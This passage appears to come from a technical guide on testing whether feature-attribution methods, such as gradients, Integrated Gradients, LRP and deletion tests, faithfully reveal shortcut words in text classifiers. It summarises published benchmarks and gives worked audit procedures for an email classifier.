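Deleting "forwarded" from a few dozen emails can settle a disagreement about that word, but an audit ranks thousands of words, too many to check this way, so the auditor needs to know which method to trust on the model at hand. One way to find out is to fine-tune a model whose most important word is known in advance and see which methods rank that word first.

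### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with BERT and an LSTM. They used the SST-2 and IMDB film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They added invented tokens such as #0 and #1 to the vocabulary and built three kinds of shortcut from them:

- **Single token:** a text containing #0 has label 0, and a text containing #1 has label 1.
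- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

To make the synthetic examples, they sampled real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a special token alone didn't mark a text as synthetic.

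Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the BERT models trained on the mixed data averaged 99.91% accuracy. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which is chance. The planted tokens were therefore the only useful evidence in those texts, so a faithful method should rank them first.

The main measure is precision at k, the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Each cell below lists BERT's results for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts, in that order.

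| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean over dimensions | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
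| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |

The norm of the plain gradient, the simplest method in the table, found nearly every planted token. Using the gradient's mean instead of its norm cut precision by more than half, because positive and negative values cancel.

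The LSTM gave almost the opposite result. Gradient times input found the single token every time on all three datasets, while the gradient norm had a precision of about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts. Success on an easy shortcut also did not reliably predict success on a harder one. On IMDB, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 for the LSTM's single token to 0.35 for the token in context.

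For Integrated Gradients on BERT, the mask token was usually the best baseline, and explaining a logit worked better than explaining a probability. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision for the single token on SST-2 from 0.71 to 0.48. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine cases, probably because BERT first normalizes each token's embedding. Normalization undoes any scaling of the summed word and position vectors, so shrinking them toward zero barely changes the output until they are almost zero. The gradients along the path then all point in the same direction, and averaging them gives the same ranking as a single gradient. A completeness check would expose this problem, because the scores would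 sum to almost zero even if F(x) − F(x′) were large.

Gradient norms have no sign, so an auditor who uses them to find a word must still apply a signed method or delete the word to learn which class it supports.

Bastings and colleagues used only one training run per model and did not test LRP. Their planted tokens were new to BERT, so only fine-tuning had shaped those embeddings, which could favour some methods over others. The tokens also completely determined the label, whereas "forwarded" usually appears with a real description of an emergency. A weaker planted shortcut would be more realistic, but then nobody would know the correct ranking.

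### Repeating the test on another model

Suppose the gas company has 10,000 training emails for its two-class classifier. The auditor can adapt the procedure as follows:

1. Choose a shortcut like the ones the audit is looking for. An existing word works too, as long as no training email contradicts the rule.
2. Copy 2,000 training emails, insert the shortcut at random positions, and let it decide each label. Use each label equally often and add the copies to the original 10,000.
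3. Fine-tune the same pretrained model on the mixed data with the same settings as before. Its accuracy on ordinary test emails should be almost unchanged.
4. Build a test set of 500 emails with the shortcut. The new model should get nearly all of them right, and the original classifier should get about half.
5. Compute scores for these emails with every method under consideration, including different baselines and ways of combining dimensions.
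6. Calculate precision at k and the mean rank, which is how far down the list one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.
7. Repeat with a two-token shortcut and another random seed.

Here is the calculation for four emails with a two-token shortcut:

| Email | Ranks of the planted tokens | Planted tokens in the top two | Precision at 2 | Rank needed to find both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
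| A | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| B | 1 and 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| D | 4 and 8 | 0 | 0.0 | 8 |
| Mean | | | 0.5 | 5 |

A method that always ranked one planted token first and the other twentieth would also have a precision of 0.5, but its mean rank would be 20. An auditor who read only the top ten words would miss half of the shortcut.

This procedure tests the methods on a model that has the same architecture and pretrained starting point as the audited classifier and shares most of its training data. The result should therefore carry over to the audited classifier better than one from a published benchmark, though this isn't guaranteed.

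### Using grammar as the answer

Arras and colleagues built a verb benchmark that needs no retraining. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. The researchers collected about 29,000 samples of real text, found each verb's subject with an automatic parser, and explained the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, counting only cases where the model chose the correct form. ALTI-Logit adds up each token's contributions through the attention layers and treats the attention weights as constants.

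| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
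| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

The gradient norm worked very well in the planted-shortcut test on BERT, but it would give an auditor poor results on a Llama model. Arras and colleagues left out Integrated Gradients because it takes a lot of computation and its settings, such as the baseline, need tuning.

These pretrained models had not been fine-tuned for the task. Grammar is also an imperfect guide to which words a model relies on. In "the keys that were on the table are", the word "were", like "keys", indicates that the next verb should be plural. If a model relied on "were", a faithful method would highlight it, but the benchmark would count that as a miss.

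Wrong labels in the benchmark also affect a method's score. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank) was about 0.60 on that benchmark. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 after using the correct subjects.

The choice of measure can also invalidate the test. One of their measures counted the subject token as correct if its score was positive, and any other token as correct if its score was zero or negative. Random scores got 0.50 on this measure and AttnLRP got 0.38 on BERT-base. Other words can legitimately support the right verb form, but the measure counts positive scores on them as errors.

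### Passages that contradict what the model knows

When a model answers questions about a text, an invented fact in that text can show what the model relied on. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models passages such as one placing the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, and one that answers "Newport" must have relied on memory. The test is whether someone who sees only the attribution scores can tell which happened.

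The tests covered five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In this setting, Integrated Gradients scores removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about where the answer came from. Leave-one-out scores typically removed about 20%, and MechLight, a new method based on a single attention head, removed about 17%. MechLight did best overall, but it picks its attention head according to which answer the model gave, and that choice may itself help separate the two cases.

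When Sun and colleagues put two long passages in the prompt, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out favoured the later one, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. The pattern persisted when they swapped the passages. They ran Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline and only ten steps, so a more careful calculation might have done better. Still, they note that it had scored well on standard faithfulness tests, so a method can pass those tests and fail when the answer is known.

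### Deletion tests

Those standard tests delete words and watch the output, so they work on the audited model itself and need no planted token. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give evidence for their answers, established the two most common measures. With p for the probability of the predicted class:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words alone)

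A good attribution should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the probability, and low on sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly preserve it. A deletion curve extends the removal test by removing one word at a time and recording the probability after each removal.

Suppose a method ranks the words of "Forwarded gas smell near boiler" in the order they appear, and the classifier gives the email a 0.95 probability of being urgent.

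| Words deleted | Probability, most important first | Probability, least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. Deleting the other three words leaves "forwarded gas" with a probability of 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The probabilities after one to five deletions average 0.354 in the first column and 0.742 in the second, a gap of about 0.39, and a better ranking has a larger gap.

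A comprehensiveness of 0.55 means little without a comparison. If deleting two random words lowers the probability by 0.30 on average, the ranking accounts for only 0.25 of the drop. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) builds this comparison into the test. It keeps the top 20% of tokens, measures how much of the prediction survives, and repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the top-ranked tokens do, so 50% is no better than chance.

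### Is a text with missing words a fair test?

Deleting words from an email can leave a fragment such as "Smell near boiler", which doesn't look like any email the classifier saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that deletion tests therefore don't measure what people expect. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with the mask token and compares the outputs. The model never saw a mask token during this training, so its output for one depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. The explanation depends on those factors too, although people take it to describe what the model learned from the data.

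The problem depends partly on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed random words from sentences in five ways and measured the accuracy of ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when they hid words from the model's attention or replaced them with the mask token. For BERT on SST-2, replacing words with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy may be a poor measure of how unnatural those filled-in sentences are, because a likely filler such as "dull" adds new evidence about the review.

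Their main remedy is to make such inputs familiar by adding, during fine-tuning, a copy of every training text with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. The highest comprehensiveness that a random search could find also fell on every dataset they compared, by as much as 24 points, so unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, introduced in the discussion of baselines, goes further and builds masking into pretraining.

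Retraining produces a different classifier, so it is of little help in auditing one already in use. Basu and Chakraborty don't retrain the model. They run every test twice, once deleting the unwanted tokens and once replacing them with tokens from other texts. They treat agreement between the two results as strong evidence and the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and ask a second language model to fill the gaps with fluent text that fits another label. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A good attribution method should need less masking to change the prediction. The table gives the average percentage masked for Gemma-2b, a small generator, with one of their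 three editing models.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Fine-tuned, AG-News | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 |

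On the fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, gradient norms did best and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random scores. The test was unfair to Integrated Gradients, which was run with a zero baseline and only five steps. On AG-News, which has four topics, no method was much better than chance. The editing model could also flip a label by inserting a shortcut that the classifier uses, regardless of which words the method had selected.

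The experiment suggests that the objection matters less for fine-tuned classifiers. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as unusual if the classifier scored it as less likely than 99% of the original sentences. By this measure, deleting or masking words on SST-2 made at most 2.3% of texts unusual for the fine-tuned model, but between 20% and nearly 100% for the instruction-tuned one. These percentages are weak evidence on their own, because fine-tuning may have made the model worse at recognising odd text. Stronger evidence is that, for the fine-tuned model, the attribution methods ranked in much the same order under simple deletion as under fluent replacement.

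Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average the probability of the model's response over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so they don't have to choose a single replacement. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's original probability to this average. They applied the method to eight models but only seven prompts, too few to show whether it ranks words better than deletion does.

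### Recent comparisons on language models

Basu and Chakraborty applied their win rates to seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradient methods. These methods often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. About half of the 18 combinations had win rates between 45% and 50%, only slightly worse than random, but one had a win rate of 29.5%.

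Changing how tokens were removed sometimes reversed the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review badly damages the text. Most differences were smaller, and only 5 of the 28 attention results crossed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They did not test LRP or Integrated Gradients.

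Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compare more methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They record the probability of the correct next token, once with the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens set to zero and once with all other token embeddings set to zero. The table shows the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of top-ranked tokens, so higher is better.

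| Method | Factual completions | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The researchers' own method performed best. It handles the softmax the way AttnLRP does, but they didn't compare it with AttnLRP. Integrated Gradients did much better here than in the tests by Sun and colleagues or those by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh. The test removes tokens by setting them to zero, which may favour Integrated Gradients if its baseline is also zero.

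Plain gradients are close to chance on a Llama model, as they were in the grammar benchmark. Tan and colleagues also found them less faithful than LRP on 60 language model failures, while AttnLRP and CP-LRP performed about equally well. Part of their evidence is that LRP highlighted instructions such as "not allowed", which relies on judging whether the attributions look plausible.

For a BERT classifier, an auditor should try the gradient norm alongside LRP. For Llama models, these results give no reason to abandon AttnLRP as the default. The evidence on Integrated Gradients is mixed, so an auditor should test the exact configuration before choosing that method.

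Newer deletion tests need the same scrutiny as the attribution methods they evaluate. Some remove only part of a token's information, depending on its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that such tests can be unfair when one method's scores are higher on average, because they then preserve different amounts of the text for different methods. It proposes keeping the same expected amount for every method.

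### Randomizing the model's weights

An easier check tests only whether the scores depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and recomputed the explanation after each step. If the explanation hardly changes even though the model no longer works, it can't be describing what the model learned.

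Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back, produced almost the same pictures throughout. They looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a program can find without any trained model. The equivalent in text would be a method that always highlights nouns or rare words. (A companion test, which retrains the model on random labels, resembles the experiment on position bias.)

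The results were less clear for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. After the top layers were randomized, the signed scores had almost no rank correlation with the originals, but the absolute scores still resembled the originals because both methods multiply by the input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients on an image network after randomizing only the last layer.

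Randomizing the output layer of a two-class text classifier reverses the sign of the explained output about half the time. The correlation between signed scores before and after randomization can therefore average zero even if the method highlights the same words, so an auditor should compare absolute scores as well.

Passing this check is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that computed meaningless scores from the model's weights would pass easily. Plain gradients passed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, but on Llama they were barely better than chance at finding a verb's subject.

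Failing the check is not always conclusive either, because the result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and produced a visibly different map for the random model. When a picture shows a single object on a plain background, any method has little else to highlight. The email auditor should likewise run the check on emails with several possible cues, such as "forwarded", a description of a leak and a customer's address.

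## Confirming reliance by changing the text

If "forwarded" ranks highest for "urgent", the auditor still has only a hypothesis that the classifier relies on the word, even if the attribution method did well on planted shortcuts. To test this, the auditor changes the word in real emails and records the classifier's output.

### Why a score is only a hypothesis

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attribution method can give the same score to opposite model behaviours. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

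A model with a single feature x illustrates the problem. The baseline is 0 and the actual value is 1, so completeness fixes the score of x at f(1) − f(0). The table lists the model's outputs, which are joined by straight lines that continue beyond x = 1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
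| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

Now suppose a user sees only the scores for one input and has to decide whether the output is flat or rising there. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "rising" when the model is rising, and specificity is the probability of answering "flat" when it is flat. Each counts the model on which the user's rule does worst. The theorem states that for any rule,

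specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rising" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. In this sense, the methods are "no better than random guessing". The comparison concerns what the methods can guarantee across a whole class of models, and does not mean that scores are wrong half the time in practice.

The theorem requires, first, that the feature can vary around its actual value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the question is about. Second, the class of possible models must include any function that behaves as specified near the input and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this second condition.

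The first condition matters a lot for a text audit. Deleting a word is closer to moving it to the baseline than to changing it slightly, and the theorem doesn't apply to questions whose range includes the baseline. With one feature, the score equals the effect of deleting it. With several, the two may differ, as when "gas" and "smell" each score ½ although deleting either lowers the output by a full point. The theorem also doesn't settle whether a particular trained model is better behaved than the worst one in its class, or whether scores from many texts together are more informative than scores from one. Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss LRP.

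Their experiments used tables of numbers and images, not text. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing on almost every task, while gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables. They propose querying the model directly instead. In their example, checking whether an output is sensitive to ten pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations for a 90% chance of detection. Words are easier to test because a word is either in the email or not, so two evaluations per email measure the effect of removing it.

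### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An auditor has to suspect a word before testing it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help users who don't already suspect a cue. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class as a cue. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue and class they tested.

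When the researchers knew the cue and made attribution maps for images that contained it, the maps revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. On images without the cue, the maps didn't reliably distinguish the flawed model from the normal one. Attribution methods also highlighted a cue that the model did not use.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment. Some saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Others saw different kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants detect shortcuts when they had not been warned about possible shortcuts. When they had been warned, only an explanation based on named concepts helped, and only for visible cues.

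All of this evidence comes from images, and a corpus-level ranking of words gives a user more information than a few heat maps. Clusters of explanations have revealed unsuspected source tags in horse pictures and ratings in film reviews, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Still, a ranking with nothing odd in it is weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts, especially ones with no single location, such as the blur in an image or the tone or length of an email.

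### Testing one suspected feature

A counterfactual edit is a minimal change that removes a feature from a text and leaves its correct label unchanged. The auditor of the email classifier can use such edits as follows:

1. **Write the suspicion as a rule** that a program can check, such as "the first word is *forwarded*, in any capitalisation".
2. **Find texts where the rule contradicts the label.** In the test set of 2,000 emails, 30 routine ones contain "forwarded". If the classifier labels 21 of these 30 as urgent, but only 24 of the other 1,570 routine emails, the suspicion is worth pursuing. The 30 may differ from the rest in other ways, so this isn't yet proof.
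3. **Edit the emails.** Delete "forwarded" from some urgent emails that have it, and insert it into some routine emails that don't. Replacing it with a synonym such as "relayed" could hide the effect.
4. **Check that the meaning holds.** Ask someone who hasn't seen the classifier's outputs to label the edited emails, and discard any whose label has changed. Run the rule again to confirm that the feature is gone.
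5. **Measure the paired change** in the explained output, here the "urgent" logit minus the "routine" logit, for each email before and after the edit.
6. **Edit a control word** in the same emails. It should be about as common as "forwarded", irrelevant to the label, and low in the attribution ranking.

The control edits are necessary because any edit can slightly change a classifier's output, for instance by producing an unusual sentence. Here are invented results for eight urgent emails, with "regarding" as the control word.

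| Email | Drop after deleting "forwarded" | Drop after deleting "regarding" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.64, so the standard error of their mean is 0.64/√8 ≈ 0.23. With eight pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about 1.1 to 2.1. Zero is far outside this interval, so the classifier relies on "forwarded" in emails like these. With 100 emails and the same spread, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 1.7.

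Email 4's score barely changed, so the auditor should read that email. If it also contains "fwd", deleting both words at once would show whether the model uses one when the other is missing. Counting how many labels change would also help, since a drop of 1.7 doesn't change the label of an email that started at 6.

### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava automated most of this procedure for their UNMASK study, which the first section used to separate correlation from use. Their system works in six stages:

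1. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads 5,000 training texts in batches of 40, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. For the sentence pairs of MNLI, it proposed 625.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and a program merges near-duplicates. This left 172 patterns.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that predict a label in 70% of the data and again in the other 30%. The system keeps the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision.
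4. A screening step takes texts where the pattern contradicts the correct label and checks whether the classifier predicts the pattern's label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended answer.
6. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the rewriting lowers its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01.

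The table shows all ten MNLI patterns. The drops are the average fall in BERT's probability, in percentage points, over three training runs.

| Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio | Drop | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | both |
| Shared words over half of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | both |
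| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
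| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | neither |

The paper's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but its tables give that ratio for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". Removing the negation words from 421 pairs lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points, which is evidence that BERT uses them. The odds ratio could not have predicted this drop. Overlap patterns had the largest drops despite ratios of only 3 to 3.5, while RoBERTa hardly reacted to three patterns with ratios between 3.35 and 8.05.

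The "neither" verdict is less certain for the last pattern. Its average drop was about as large as those of several confirmed patterns, but the test had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's statistical power at 0.34, so it would miss an effect of that size about two times in three. The test failed to confirm that BERT uses the pattern, but this doesn't show that BERT doesn't use it.

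There are also reasons to treat the drops as upper limits. When a text contained several patterns, the system removed them together, so each drop can include the effect of the others. There were also no control edits. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 rewritten MNLI pairs had clearly kept their label. If one entailment in ten became neutral, even a classifier with no shortcut should lower its entailment probability on those pairs, which could produce an average drop of up to 10 points.

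RoBERTa provides a partial control because it was tested on the same rewritten pairs. For the three patterns that only BERT uses, RoBERTa's average change was below 3 points, so altered labels are unlikely to explain BERT's drops. The comparison doesn't help with the overlap patterns, because both models' results changed about equally. Better evidence comes from HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words even when the second doesn't follow from the first. On the pairs where word overlap points to the wrong answer, BERT got 9.5% right and RoBERTa 80.5%, so BERT clearly relies on overlap. RoBERTa's similar drop on the overlap patterns may come partly from the heavy rewriting needed to leave two sentences with almost no words in common.

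On film reviews, the system found no patterns that BERT relied on. It selected ten patterns each for SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and could test five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB ones. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava, who tested one model with one random seed, interpret the patterns as correlations that the model has learned to ignore. More likely, BERT follows a review's sentiment without depending on any one list of words, and because the edits had to preserve that sentiment, other words still expressed it.

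The same method can also flag legitimate evidence. On a dataset of toxic comments, all ten patterns passed, including mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, which a toxicity classifier should not treat as evidence of toxicity. Insults such as "idiot" are a good reason to call a comment toxic, yet removing them, along with any other patterns in the comment, caused the largest drop, 67 points.

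### What does attribution add?

UNMASK finds its candidates without attribution scores, and several of them, such as overlap and relative length, would not show up in a ranking of words. This raises the question of whether an auditor needs attribution at all.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, provide the most direct measurement. Metamorphic testing checks a program by changing its input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, so nobody has to know the correct output. They fine-tuned four classifiers on film reviews, news and reports from software projects. For each text, they used an attribution method to select a word and a language model to remove or weaken it. In other tests, they used the language model to insert a misleading word instead. They counted a changed prediction as a verified failure only if the new text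 was about as fluent as the old one and a separate classifier indicated that the two texts implied each other.

The study's headline result is 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler edits produced. Most of that gain comes from the language model's rewriting, because the comparison is with crude edits such as plain deletion. To isolate the contribution of attribution, one has to compare it with choosing words at random:

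| Edit by the language model | Word chosen by attribution | Word chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or weaken a word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Insert a misleading word | 2.76% | 2.67% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The attribution method was occlusion, a leave-one-out score that replaces the word instead of deleting it. Occlusion guided the edits better than Integrated Gradients or attention, so this result doesn't show that Integrated Gradients would help as much.

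The check on meaning affected the results far more than the choice of word did. Deleting the top-ranked word from film reviews changed DistilBERT's prediction in 17.57% of cases, but the check reduced this to 1.71%. Even among verified failures, some edits weaken real evidence, as when "superb" becomes "good", so a changed prediction does not always indicate a shortcut. Other failures are convincing evidence of one, such as when deleting the news agency's name "(AFP)" from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic.

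A small gain per text may still be worthwhile. Chen and Besenk looked for failures of any kind in single texts, whereas an auditor looks for words that affect many texts. In Ebert and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments, attribution had a clearer advantage over label statistics for finding such words.

Attribution should be most useful for rare cues. A name that appears in 0.3% of the training texts would occur about 15 times in UNMASK's sample of 5,000, or in roughly one of every eight batches. The language model would seldom receive a batch that contains it twice. Yet a cue that rare can have a large effect on a classifier, as the next experiment shows. An auditor should therefore collect candidates from both attribution and the language model, and test them all with the same edits.

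### Tracing a shortcut inside the model

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews after planting actors' names in the training data. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. These names were in only 72 of the training reviews (0.3%). The researchers replaced the original actor's name in the test reviews with one of the planted names.

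| Test reviews | Original actor | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that had the wrong name. Even when a name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, it lowered accuracy by 4 points.

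To find where this happens in the network, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and on a copy with a neutral name of the same length. They reran the first review, but replaced the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output from the neutral copy. If the component matters, this swap changes the difference between the two labels' logits. The largest changes came from a few attention heads in the last layers, which attended strongly to the planted name and moved the prediction toward the label associated with it. Those heads depended mainly on feedforward networks, especially the first.

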